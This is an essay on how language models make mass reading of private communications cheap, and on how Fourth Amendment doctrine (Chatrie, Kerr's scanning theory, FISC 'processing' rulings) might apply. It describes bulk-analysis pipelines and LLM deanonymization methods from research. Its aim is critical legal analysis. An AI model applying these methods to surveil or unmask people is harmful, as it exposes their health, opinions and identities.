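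The Fourth Circuit may be the first appeals court to decide how far *Chatrie* reaches. It is considering a case about the cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, which the trial court decided before *Chatrie* (WV MetroNews, 2026, *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?*). The same court ruled against Baltimore's surveillance planes, which watched people only outdoors.

### Dialled numbers, bank records and IP addresses

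*Smith* and *Miller* still bind the lower courts on records other than location data. But in *Chatrie v. United States: What Defense Counsel Need to Know*, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (2026) suggests defendants may be able to bring challenges over modern call and bank records. The association's lawyers worked on Chatrie's side, and its advice is meant to help defendants.

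The argument is a good one for call records. The Stanford experiments showed that months of them can reveal an illness or a love affair, and people don't call friends in order to share that information with the phone company. By Kagan's two measures, a long call history looks much more like location data than like the one day of dialed numbers in *Smith*. A lower court could draw that distinction without defying *Smith*, much as the Ninth Circuit did when it considered the NSA's bulk collection.

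Bank records are a harder case. They can be just as revealing as location data, but a bank is a party to its customers' payments as well as the keeper of their records. That was the reasoning in *Miller*, and it explains the result better than any claim that bank records reveal little. Alito has the stronger argument about sensitivity, since the majority never explained why a year of card payments reveals less than two hours of movements.

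*Forrester* concerned the IP addresses of websites that a suspect visited, and Kagan said nothing that clearly undermines it. A phone's own IP address, however, can indicate roughly where the phone is, and Google's Location History used such addresses along with Wi-Fi and GPS. Police who collect a phone's login addresses to trace its movements are arguably seeking what *Chatrie* protects, but the link with location is much weaker if they only want to know which customer was using an address.

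### Search terms and chatbot conversations

A keyword warrant orders a search company to identify everyone who looked up a particular phrase, such as the address of a house that somebody later burned down. Before *Chatrie*, Colorado's highest court held that people's Google searches are private, and Pennsylvania's disagreed. According to NC Criminal Law, *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on applying the third-party doctrine to digital records of this kind.

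The government's best reply relies on Kagan's definition of sharing as "wanting a third party to see or use" the information. Somebody who types a question into a search engine does want the company to use it. But people who turned on Location History also wanted Google to use their movements, for instance to warn them about traffic on their commute, and Kagan still did not think they had shared them. Search terms also reveal what a person is thinking, which location data can only suggest. It would be strange to protect location data showing a visit to a clinic but not a question the patient typed into a search engine in the waiting room.

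The defence lawyers' association sees no difference between chatbot prompts and searches, and expects police to seek warrants for everyone who asked a chatbot about a certain topic. Chats are in some ways easier to protect than searches. Users return to old conversations and often treat them as notes, so they resemble the documents and calendars on Kagan's list. Under Gorsuch's approach, the user's claim would be stronger if they could edit, export and delete their chats. However, the company's own system is the other party to the conversation, much as the bank was a party to the customer's transactions in *Miller*. On balance, the reasoning in *Chatrie* favours the user, because Kagan treated a company's access as simply a result of using a service.

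One difficulty is that she wrote about the ordinary things that *cell-phone users* do, while people also talk to chatbots on laptops and office computers. A court that took the phrase literally would protect a question typed on a phone but apply the third-party doctrine to the same question typed on a laptop.

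## How cheaply and how well can language models read content?

Call records are easy for computers to process because the number, time and duration are always in the same places. Conversations have no fixed layout, and people interrupt each other, joke, change language and mention things they both know about.

Before language models, agencies could search content in bulk by paying people to listen or by looking for keywords. Keyword search is cheap but crude. The woman who phoned the clinic told her sister by email that she was seeing Dr Osei again and was frightened that "it has come back". A search for "cancer" would miss that email and return horoscopes for the star sign. In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) makes the same point about governments such as China's, whose keyword censorship people easily get round. In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance.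 AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, Schneier (2023) guessed that Google stopped choosing advertisements from the text of people's Gmail messages because the keyword data was too poor to be useful.

### What a model can do that a keyword cannot

With a language model, an analyst can ask a question instead of searching for a keyword. Asking "Is this person worried about her health?" would find the woman's email, although it contains none of the obvious terms. The model can also connect "again" with "come back" and infer a relapse. It can draw similar inferences from slang, bad spelling or a message in Portuguese, and it can summarize an hour of conversation in a paragraph.

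Schneier lists questions an agency could ask about a large store of conversations, such as who discussed a subject last month, how the discussion changed, and whether anyone told a certain person to do what he did. The last question is almost impossible to answer with keywords, because someone can give an instruction in any words.

Such a search usually runs in stages. Software first uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, to find the messages closest to the question. A cheap model then reads those messages, and a more expensive one checks the few that remain. The agency can keep the embeddings, so it doesn't have to read everything again for the next question. According to OpenAI's *Pricing*, its cheapest embedding model costs two cents per million tokens.

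### The price of reading a day's words

Matthias Mehl and colleagues, who fitted 396 American and Mexican students with recorders, estimated in 2007 that people speak about 16,000 words a day. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so a day's speech comes to about 21,000 tokens. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, gives the price of GPT-6 Luna, a small model released in September, as $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. Reading the day's words therefore costs

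21,000 × $0.10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0021,

or about a fifth of a cent. A 150-word summary adds about a hundredth of a cent. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 64 minutes.

| Whose words, for one day | Model reads the text | Human reading time | Transcribing the speech first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $0.0021 | About 1 hour | $0.32 to $0.64 |
| A city of 1 million | $2,100 | About 1 million hours | $320,000 to $640,000 |
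| A country of 340 million | $710,000 | About 340 million hours | $110 million to $220 million |

At this price, having a language model read every word spoken in a country the size of the United States would cost about $260 million a year. The same work would take more than 40 million people reading eight hours a day, every day.

Reading is only part of the total cost. The words must first be collected, and no agency records most of what people say, because they say it face to face. Speech must also be transcribed, for which OpenAI charges between $0.003 and $0.006 a minute and Google about $0.005. At 150 words a minute, a day's speech lasts about 107 minutes, so transcribing it costs 150 to 300 times as much as having a model read the transcript. For the whole country, transcription would cost between $40 billion and $80 billion a year. An agency with its own computers could pay much less,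 because some good transcription models are free to download. Storing the text costs little, since a year of one person's words takes up about 35 megabytes, roughly as much as ten phone photos. Checking the model's answers costs more, and the amount depends on how often the model is wrong.

Written messages need no transcription, and agencies often hold them already. In the Warshak case, investigators obtained about 27,000 emails. If the emails averaged 200 words, GPT-6 Luna could read them all for about 72 cents, while a person reading full-time would need nine weeks.

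These prices are also falling quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* reports that on 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of Luna's predecessor to $0.20 per million tokens read, which implies a previous price of $1. The price of the cheapest current model in the range therefore fell tenfold in two months. OpenAI still lists a 2023 version of GPT-4 at $30 per million, at which a day's words would cost 63 cents. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* advertised the July cuts as making it economical to analyse documents and classify customer conversations on a large scale. The lower prices could make similar analysis economical for an intelligence agency.

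Cheaper models are less capable, though, and a subtle judgement may need a stronger one. GPT-6 Astra is stronger and costs $10 per million tokens, according to OpenAI's price list. At that price, reading one person's content for a day costs 21 cents, and reading the whole city's costs $210,000. The sensible method is to give Astra only the content that Luna has picked out.

Content still costs more to analyse than metadata. Searching a person's call records with an ordinary database costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to have a language model read their messages. In an investigation of one person, or a thousand, both costs are too small to influence anyone's decision, but the difference still matters when an agency wants to read a whole country's communications.

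Cheap reading may also lead to more collection. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei argued that governments used to have little reason to record conversations on a vast scale because they could not sort through them, but that with AI "it could all be transcribed, interpreted, and triangulated". If he is right, the amount of content agencies hold is not a fixed limit on what they can read.

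### A rule based on cost

In *Jones*, Justice Alito remarked that surveillance used to be difficult and costly, but he gave no figures. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates that an FBI agent costs about $50 an hour, and that following a car covertly takes five agents in five cars, at $275 an hour. Over the 28 days at issue in *Jones*, that comes to $184,800. A GPS tracker costs $240 for the same period, including the agents' time to install and remove it. One phone company charged police $30 a month to locate a customer's phone.

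Based on these figures, they proposed a rule of thumb that using a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. The rule fits the cases well. The radio beeper in *Knotts*, which the Supreme Court allowed, still needed two agents in a car, so it was only about two and a half times cheaper than following a suspect with five cars. GPS tracking was nearly 300 times cheaper than a beeper.

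Bankston and Soltani counted only the cost of acquiring information, not the cost of reviewing it. That made sense for locations, which are quick to plot on a map, but for conversations, reviewing is the expensive part. At their rate of $50 an hour, paying a human to read the same day's words costs more than 20,000 times as much as using GPT-6 Luna, far beyond their threshold.

The rule is difficult to apply here, though, because it compares each technique with the previous generation of technology, such as GPS with beepers rather than with eighteenth-century constables. The previous way of searching messages in bulk was by keyword, which was cheaper than using a language model, so on that comparison language models would not trigger the rule. But an agency now learns more for its money. To take that into account, a court would have to compare the model with the cheapest older method that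 gave equally good answers, which was a person reading the messages.

The rule would also add little where police already need a warrant for content. It matters more for messages that agencies already hold, such as Americans' communications that foreign intelligence programmes collect without a warrant. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* discusses these communications.

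### Working out who wrote something

Reading well includes noticing what the writer did not mean to reveal. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models comments by several hundred Reddit users and asked them to infer personal facts such as location, age, sex and income. One comment mentioned getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre particularly associated with Melbourne. GPT-4, the best model, matched careful human readers on its first guess about 85 per cent of the time, though those readers may sometimes have been wrong. Staab and colleagues estimated that it cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

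In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from their posts. The users had all linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, and declined to guess for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

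The researchers acknowledge that people who publish a link to their LinkedIn page are making little effort to stay anonymous. A harder test used 33 of the interviews that Anthropic had conducted with 125 scientists about their use of AI and had published with some details removed. The researchers judged that the agent had identified nine scientists correctly and two wrongly. These numbers are less certain because the researchers had no list of true names to check against.

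To test larger groups, the researchers built a system that tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, without searching the web. A model wrote a short biography from each person's posts, and embeddings narrowed the candidates to the 100 most similar. A second model chose one or declined, and a third checked the choice. When tuned so that 99 per cent of its matches were correct, the system found 45 per cent of the people. An older method, based on a 2008 attack on anonymous film ratings from Netflix, found 0.1 per cent. Embeddings alone found 4 per cent, so most of the gain came from having models read and reason about the shortlisted biographies.

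The older method needs structured data, such as ratings out of five, so the researchers had to convert people's jobs and programming languages into that form before they could run it. The new system works from ordinary prose. This is the clearest experimental evidence that language models have removed one of metadata's old advantages.

People who reveal little remain hard to identify. When Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users by their opinions of films, at 90 per cent accuracy, the system found only 3 per cent of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, but 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. In a third test, they split people's Reddit comments into two periods at least a year apart and matched a third of the users at 99 per cent accuracy. The share found also fell as the number of candidates grew. On Hacker News, at 90 per cent accuracy, it was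 68 per cent among 1,000 candidates and 55 per cent among 89,000. The researchers projected 27 per cent among 100 million, far more candidates than they tested.

For the most part, the models followed the same clues a skilled investigator would have followed, but much more cheaply. Identifying a writer's native language from their English may be an exception. MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026) lists it among tasks too hard for anyone but an expert. The article also suggests that agents could give an unskilled worker the abilities of a team of trained analysts, which would change who can do this work as well as how much of it gets done.

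### Uses on real calls and messages

Prisons record most calls and tell the callers so. Kevin Elder, the president of Securus Technologies, which runs telephone services for American prisons and jails, told James O'Donnell of MIT Technology Review in December 2025 that the company had trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. For about a year it had also been piloting tools that monitor calls as they happen for signs that somebody is planning a crime. Securus did not say where the pilots were running or supply any cases that the new models had uncovered. Elder has a product to sell, so his account is good evidence that the monitoring takes place but poor evidence that it works. The calls also include the words of relatives and friends who are not prisoners.

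Israel has used machine reading on a much larger body of intercepted messages. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that its military was using commercial cloud services to transcribe and translate Palestinian calls and texts. The next month, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the country's signals intelligence service, was training an Arabic language model on intercepted conversations, about 100 billion words by one account. The unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about the people under surveillance. The journalists relied largely on unnamed insiders and could not establish whether the unit had put the chatbot into service.

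The Associated Press also described a translation error that an Israeli intelligence officer recalled. The conversation contained an Arabic word that can mean either a payment or the grip of a grenade launcher. The software chose the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation did not notice at first. Human checking gives less protection than one might expect when the checker starts from the machine's version.

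### Why most alarms would be false

Consider a model that looks for people planning a bombing in the messages of a city of 10 million, where 100 people really are planning one. Assume that it catches all 100, and that it wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else. It will then flag 100 guilty people and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 1,000 is right. In general,

share of flags that are right = (r × T) ÷ (r × T + f × (N − T)),

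where N is the number of people scanned, T the number of real targets, r the share of targets the model catches and f the share of other people it wrongly flags. When T is tiny compared with N, the result depends mostly on f. Cutting f to 0.01 per cent would leave about 1,000 false alarms, or one correct flag in 11. For half the flags to be right, f would have to be about one in 100,000.

People would still have to check the flags. Spending an hour on each of the 100,000 flags from a single day's scan would take about 50 people a year. If the model scanned every day and its errors fell at random, 97 per cent of innocent people would be flagged at least once within a year. But the errors would probably fall repeatedly on people whose slang, dialect or work resembles what the model is meant to detect, such as crime novelists and demolition contractors. That would spare most residents but make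 life worse for a few.

An agency can reduce the number of false alarms by sending the flagged messages to a stronger model. Astra could reread a day's words from all 100,000 people for about $21,000. If it also wrongly flagged 1 per cent, and its mistakes were independent of Luna's, about 1,000 false alarms would remain. But different models' mistakes are likely to overlap, because a dark joke that fools one may well fool another. Still, the Hacker News experiment suggests that rereading by stronger models helps a great deal, at least where a text contains enough detail to check.

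The same problem affects attempts to name anonymous writers. Every person in the main experiments by Lermen and colleagues had a matching account to find, and the researchers warn that when a match is unlikely, most guesses will be wrong. In their first test, the agent named the wrong person in 7 per cent of cases. If it searched for the owners of 10,000 anonymous accounts, only 100 of which belonged to somebody it could find, then at the same rates it would correctly name about 67 of those 100 and wrongly name over 700 people. A stricter setting, which the researchers recommend, would produce fewer wrong names but miss more of the real matches.

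Machine reading can still be useful, because many of the things a government might look for are not rare. If 200,000 of the 10 million people intend to join a protest, and a model catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, about 65 per cent of the people it flags will be intending to join. Scanning for opinions therefore works far better than scanning for bombers, although finding bombers is the usual justification. An error rate that would be intolerable as grounds for arrest may also be acceptable to a government that only wants to decide whose visa to delay or which meetings to watch.

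Schneier answers worries about accuracy by noting that people also miss things and get things wrong, and that AI is improving quickly. Both points are true, but a model that makes fewer mistakes per message than a person can still make many more in total, because it can read far more messages. Human listeners' mistakes could affect only people whose calls they had time to hear, and police had usually chosen those people for a reason.

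### Surveillance and spying

Schneier distinguishes spying from surveillance by comparing two jobs for a private detective. A detective hired to spy on you would hide a bug in your home and report what you said, while one hired to put you under surveillance would report where you went, whom you talked to and what you bought. The internet made surveillance cheap because phones, credit cards and email services produce the necessary records anyway. Spying stayed expensive because somebody still had to listen. Schneier thinks AI is removing the need for a human listener, and that "we are about to enter the era of mass spying".

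This is close to the legal line between content and metadata, and it explains well why language models affect one side much more than the other. The cost figures support him on the price of listening, but he overstates the role of labour when he writes that it has always been the limit on mass spying. He himself says that voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are always listening but nobody is saving the conversations yet, so a lack of recordings also limits spying.

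Some of his examples also don't fit his own distinction. He counts an e-reader's log of someone's books as surveillance, although a list of books about bankruptcy or divorce reveals a good deal about what is on the reader's mind. And several of the things he expects mass spying to uncover are relationships, such as who gives orders in an organisation and which friendships are forming or ending. Analysts have long mapped such relationships from call records. A model that reads the messages can map them better, but the result is the kind of report that his second detective would deliver.

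Yank-Jacobs discusses a version of the distinction by Zoe Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, in which surveillance tracks what people do and spying works out their intentions from what they say, think and feel. Yank-Jacobs goes further and treats spying as the successful interpretation of whatever the state has collected. By that definition, a detective who followed the woman to a hospital three times and concluded that she was ill would be spying on her, even without hearing a word she said. Schneier would call it surveillance. His definition is better for predicting what will become cheap, because it depends on the kind of material to be processed. Yank-Jacobs's definition describes the intrusion better, because the woman loses the same secret whether the detective overhears it or infers it.

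## Is it a search if a machine reads and no person does?

When police open a letter, somebody reads it. If they run a language model over a city's email, it may pass one message in a thousand to an officer and leave the rest in a database that nobody looks at. Several judges and scholars think a Fourth Amendment search begins only when a person learns something, though the people whose email the model went through might well feel that the police had searched it. Ordinary federal courts do not appear to have decided the point for language models. The closest authority is two partly declassified opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

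### The argument from human exposure

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in the *Washington Post* in December 2005 that machines cannot invade privacy by collecting and processing data, because a computer is not a sentient being. He was writing a few days after the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA was monitoring some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. He thought computer sifting protected people's privacy, because it kept intelligence officers from reading most private messages.

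Matthew Tokson, a law professor, developed the theory in *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* (2011). *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review*, quotes his view that every violation of privacy involves exposure to another person, "an observer capable of judging us and imposing social sanctions". But Tokson wanted to widen privacy protection. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court had treated an automatic telephone exchange as equivalent to a human operator, so anyone who dialled a number had disclosed it. Tokson thought that people disclose nothing when their data passes only through a company's machines, and that police should need a warrant to get it.

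It is hard to accept Posner's argument without also accepting Tokson's. If a telephone exchange counts as a person when a suspect dials a number, an agency's computer should count as one when it reads his email. The government benefits most if courts treat the exchange as a listener and the agency's computer as a tool.

The theory has some support from the Supreme Court. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), federal agents hid a beeper in a can of ether that a man was buying to extract cocaine. The Court held that handing him the can was not a search, even though the beeper could be used to invade his privacy, because nobody was monitoring it yet and the agents had learned nothing from it. The search came later, when they used the signal to learn that the can was inside a house.

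*Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2026) applies the idea to scans of large databases. A court could measure the size of the geofence search in *Chatrie* by the database (all of Google's location users), the filter (phones within 150 metres during one hour) or the output (19 phones). Kerr prefers the filter, and would ask what it "expressly or implicitly" exposes to human observation. The output alone is a poor measure because an empty result can be informative. If police ask which users were at a certain mosque on Friday and get no names, they learn that none of the users was there.

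A warrant from September 2025 shows how narrow a filter can be. A suspect in a child exploitation case had told an undercover investigator that he once asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal prosecutors then got a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user who had entered that question on about 18 April 2025. Finding the question could mean running software over an enormous number of chats. By Kerr's measure the search was tiny, because the government would learn only who had asked that one question.

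Questions put to an AI system are harder. Kerr's abstract lists them among the applications he evaluates, but according to the Texas note he exempts them because the technology is a black box, so the most developed version of the theory leaves out language models. The exemption makes sense within his theory. A filter of 150 metres and one hour defines exactly what counts as a match. A model asked to find "people worried about their health" applies a standard that nobody has written down, and may apply it differently to two similar emails, so nobody can say in advance what a match will expose.

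Even if machine reading is not a search, copying the messages may be a seizure, which the Fourth Amendment also regulates. Kerr argued in 2010 that copying data without looking at it is a seizure if the copying interrupts the data's possession or transmission (abstract reprinted by the privacy blogger Dissent, 2010). That would restrain an agency that wanted to copy a whole city's email for a model to read. It would offer much less protection for messages the agency already lawfully holds.

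### Drug dogs and image matching

Supporters of the theory can point to the Supreme Court's treatment of drug dogs. In *United States v. Place* (1983), agents took an air passenger's luggage and had a dog sniff it. The Court reasoned that a sniff is not a search, because the bag stays shut and the agents learn only whether it contains illegal drugs. Place still won, because the agents had kept his luggage for 90 minutes. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Court applied this reasoning to a car that police had stopped for speeding. It held that nobody has a legitimate interest in possessing contraband, so a technique that reveals only contraband does not invade legitimate privacy. The Court distinguished the thermal imager in *Kyllo*, which could also reveal lawful activities such as taking a bath.

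Justice Souter replied in dissent that the infallible dog is a legal fiction. When a dog signals by mistake, officers open an innocent person's car and see whatever is in it. This objection is stronger for a language model, which can produce false alarms across a whole city in one day.

The bigger difference is that a model can look for anything, and most of what it can look for is legal. *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, imagines an algorithm that flags a man who has bought fertilizer and a large truck and emailed someone with a Lebanese address. An agent pulls his bank records, his purchases, the websites he has visited and a list of his contacts, and concludes that he was asking his uncle for advice about expanding his farm. A dog's alert, if correct, reveals one illegal object, but this alert was based entirely on innocent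 facts and led an agent to details of the man's family and business.

The Texas note compares the surveillance court's reasoning to a softened version of *Caballes*, because the court saw intelligence analysts as limited to looking for foreign intelligence, much as a drug dog is limited to drugs. The comparison favors the agencies, because two people can have a lawful conversation that counts as foreign intelligence, and their interest in keeping it private is as legitimate as anybody's. The statutory definition, quoted in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), includes information about a foreign country that relates to American foreign affairs. If the information concerns an American, it must be necessary to those affairs.

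Software that recognises known images of child sexual abuse is much closer to a drug dog. A company computes a short string of characters, called a hash, from each file a user sends and compares it with the hashes of images people have already identified as illegal. A match means the file is almost certainly one of those images, and the software reports nothing about the user's other photographs. The Fourth Amendment does not regulate scans that a private company runs for its own purposes, so court cases have mostly concerned what officials may do after a match.

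In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL sent the email to a national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, held that the clearinghouse was acting for the government and had carried out a search. AOL's software had revealed nothing about the other three images, which could have been private.

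Courts disagree about the harder case, in which an officer opens only the matching file. Officers may normally repeat a private party's search without a warrant if they go no further. The Fifth Circuit in 2018 and the Sixth Circuit in 2020 let officers open matching files because a match left almost no doubt about what they would see. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google's software had matched four images, but no Google employee had opened Wilson's files, and an agent who looked at them learned much more than Google's brief label had told him. The Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth in *United States v. Maher* (2024) but upheld the conviction because the officers had acted in good faith.

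*Wilson* and *Maher* fit the exposure theory well, since the first person to look at the file was a government agent. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits relied on the accuracy of matching and did not say that software counts as a human viewer. A person had also identified the original image at some point. Still, their approach would be dangerous if courts applied it to language models. The government would argue that it needs no warrant to run a model because the model's reading exposes nothing, and then that it needs no warrant to open a message because the model's label has already exposed it. The government cannot fairly make both arguments. A model's guess that an email is about a crime is also far less certain than a hash match, and nobody has seen the email before.

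### The surveillance court and "processing"

Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. If an American writes to one of those foreigners, the agencies may collect that message too. Analysts need a recorded justification before they query this data, though the agencies have sometimes broken this rule. The Act defines a query as using one or more terms to retrieve "contents or noncontents", so the line between metadata and content makes no difference here.

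In 2023 the NSA changed its rules so that much of what its computers do to the data would count as "processing" instead of querying. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, explains in *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* (2023) that processing makes information intelligible or organises it, for instance by labelling or indexing, before an analyst runs a query. Analysts often cannot run a query until the data has been processed.

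The Texas note reproduces the definition of processing, which includes any machine-initiated action "designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" the information. But an action is not processing if it presents information for human inspection, or if it produces information without human inspection and "makes affirmative use" of it for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention.

The table applies this definition to things a language model could do. The fourth and sixth rows follow the court's own examples, and the rest are interpretations of the wording, not rulings.

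| What the machine does | Does it count as processing? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes and translates an intercepted call | Yes, because this makes it intelligible |
| Labels an email "health", or computes an embedding of it | Yes, because this labels or organises it |
| Summarises every message and stores the summaries unread | Probably, if the summaries only help to organise the data |
| Copies a selection of messages into a smaller database | Yes, at least for one classified NSA system |
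| Shows an analyst the emails labelled "health" | No, because a person inspects them |
| Adds the writer of an email to a no-fly list | No, because this is affirmative use |

The court approved the change in April 2023. It reasoned that a query always retrieves something, and that everything from entering the search term to getting the result is a single act. A computer that labels messages retrieves nothing, so the query rules apply only when somebody runs a query on the labelled data. The classified system in the fourth row builds smaller datasets automatically, but analysts still have to run queries to see what is in them. The court also noted that the smaller datasets were less likely to contain information about Americans.

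The court did not adopt Posner's position. It thought automated analysis could seriously disadvantage Americans even without human inspection, and gave the example of the no-fly list. An algorithm that inspects retrieved messages raises the same concern as an analyst who does. The court focused on whether anyone or anything was using the information.

The constitutional ruling was also narrower than it may seem. The court weighed the intrusion, which it considered small compared with human review, against the government's strong interest in foreign intelligence. It found the processing reasonable, which is different from holding that processing is not a search. Courts also recognise a foreign-intelligence exception to the warrant requirement, and a city police force that ran a model over stored email would not qualify for it.

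In April 2024 the court extended its reasoning to a new tool at the CIA. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications* quotes the tool's purpose as "to help CIA personnel review large volumes of information efficiently". The tool automatically processes Section 702 data as it arrives. An analyst must switch it on when making a query, and it then returns only information related to the query's terms. The CIA's rules, unlike the NSA's, had no separate category for processing, but the court found the tool similar enough for the same reasoning to apply. In its summary of the result, ODNI (2024) said the tool processes information in a way that "does not involve a query".

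The government redacted the rest of the description, so outsiders do not know whether the tool uses a language model. The Texas note suggests it probably resembles a search engine that uses one, with embeddings computed in advance. That design would explain why the tool works on data as it arrives and responds only to a query, but a simpler indexing program could also do both.

The rules seem to have lasted at least another year. In March 2025 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved NSA query procedures identical to ones it had already accepted. The American Prospect reported in May 2026 that a newer opinion was still classified, so the court may have changed its approach since.

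Under the 2023 reasoning, a model could read, translate and label every message an agency holds before any analyst has a reason to look. The Cato Institute (2016), a libertarian think tank, called a similar practice "pre-search" in a comment on Baltimore's surveillance planes. An investigator searching the woods ordinarily decides what to look for before he starts. In a pre-search, he first takes a snapshot of everything in the woods so that he can quickly find whatever he later decides to look for. Cato argued that people's interest in being secure from unreasonable searches is the same in either order.

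Once a model has read and labelled the messages, an analyst who could previously search for a name or a word can search for everybody who is frightened, in debt or angry with their government. The court could reply that a label nobody retrieves harms nobody, which is true of any single label, but the labels together make these broader searches possible. The requirement to justify a query still restrains them, but it is now almost the only restraint.

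### Human observability

The Texas note tries to supply a principle the court left unstated. Its test is whether an automated system makes protected information observable to people. The note treats information as inert while it stays inside the system, however much the machine processes it. It would have courts look closely at any act that moves information into the system, by collecting it, or out of the system, by producing something people can observe. On this view, the NSA's and CIA's processing is an intermediate step that deserves no extra scrutiny.

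This goes further than the older theory of writers such as Bruce Boyden, who thought every privacy violation needed a person at some point and described a computer as at most a tool for human spying. The Texas note finds this unpersuasive because firms already let software act on people without human involvement, for instance to moderate their posts. Its test covers the no-fly list even if no official ever sees the listing, because a listed passenger or an airline can observe the result. The test is only a threshold, so once information becomes observable, a court still has to decide whether the government acted reasonably.

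The test is easy to apply when a system has a clear boundary and a person outside it receives the answer. It is harder to apply to networks of AI agents. One model could summarise intercepted messages, a second could use the summaries to decide whose messages to collect next, and a third could write a threat score to a border agency's computer. If one boundary surrounds all three, almost no information has left it. If each model has its own boundary, information crosses one at every step, but no person has seen it. The note defines "observable" broadly enough to include anything a person could perceive or interact with, so a secret score that lengthens a traveller's questioning probably counts. But the test then depends on whether the machine's work has consequences, and Posner's point that a computer is not sentient no longer matters.

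The note also concludes that analysts must keep starting the queries themselves, because current AI could not justify one without first looking at the protected data. That seems too confident. A model can write a plausible justification from an analyst's instructions alone, and by late 2026 agents were doing much harder office work. The stronger reason to require a person is that someone should be answerable if the justification is false.

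### When officials see only the conclusion

Suppose an agency runs a model over all the email in a city of 10 million and gets back only a list of people who intend to join a protest. No official reads any of the messages. The exposure theory, properly applied, treats this as a search because the list reveals what the people on it wrote. *Kyllo* and *Carpenter* support the same conclusion, since the government could not excuse surveillance in either case by saying it had only drawn an inference.

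The people who are not on the list are a harder problem. Use the figures from the earlier calculation, in which 200,000 residents intend to go, the model finds 90 per cent of them, and it wrongly lists 1 per cent of the rest. Anyone picked at random has a 2 per cent chance of intending to go. For somebody who is not on the list, the chance falls to

20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 9,702,000) ≈ 0.2 per cent.

An official with the list has therefore learned a little about everyone in the city. If everyone supported one of two parties and the list named one party's supporters, it would reveal as much about the people missing from it as about the people on it. Kerr's approach can account for this because he counts what a filter exposes implicitly. Under his approach, a scan for political opinions would be an enormous search, and a scan for one question about Sherlock Holmes would be a very small one. But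 a court using his measure would need to know the model's error rates, which could change whenever the agency reworded its question.

If the model's output shows only that support for the protest is strongest in three districts, it identifies nobody, and there is little objection to it under the exposure theory. Officials could still send riot police to those districts, using information they would have only because a machine had read everybody's email.

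### When the machine acts by itself

The no-fly example is a serious problem for Posner's version of the theory. If an algorithm reads a man's emails and stops him from flying, it would be strange to tell him his emails are still private because nobody read them. Tokson's definition holds up better, somewhat by accident. He described an observer who can judge people and impose sanctions on them, which in 2011 meant, in practice, a person. An AI agent that scores travellers and cancels their bookings does something close to both.

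One could argue that the man on the no-fly list has lost his freedom to fly, not his privacy, and that he should be able to contest that loss in a hearing, whatever information the decision relied on. The Texas note concedes that being on a no-fly list is not purely a privacy harm. But a hearing would not help someone who never learns why she is always questioned at the airport, and it would come after the machine had read her messages.

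Putting a person at the end of the process does not necessarily protect anyone either. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Kerr's 2025 book on digital searches, opens with Randal Reid, whom police arrested in Georgia for stealing purses in Louisiana, where he had never been. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a thief in surveillance footage. People were involved in his arrest, but the harm came from the conclusion they took from the software.

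The court's phrase "affirmative use" covers a no-fly listing. It is much less clear whether it covers smaller steps, such as keeping one person's messages longer than another's or moving them to the top of an analyst's results. Either step could count as "curating" the data, which the NSA's definition allows, and either makes it more likely that somebody will eventually read the messages.

### What speakers do when they know

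People may censor themselves because a machine is reading, even if no person ever sees the result. The woman who told her sister she was frightened might not have written that if she had known that software would label the email and store the label. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after the Snowden leaks, even though readers had no particular reason to think anyone was watching them. His study concerned surveillance in general, so it cannot show how people would react to a promise that only machines would read their messages.

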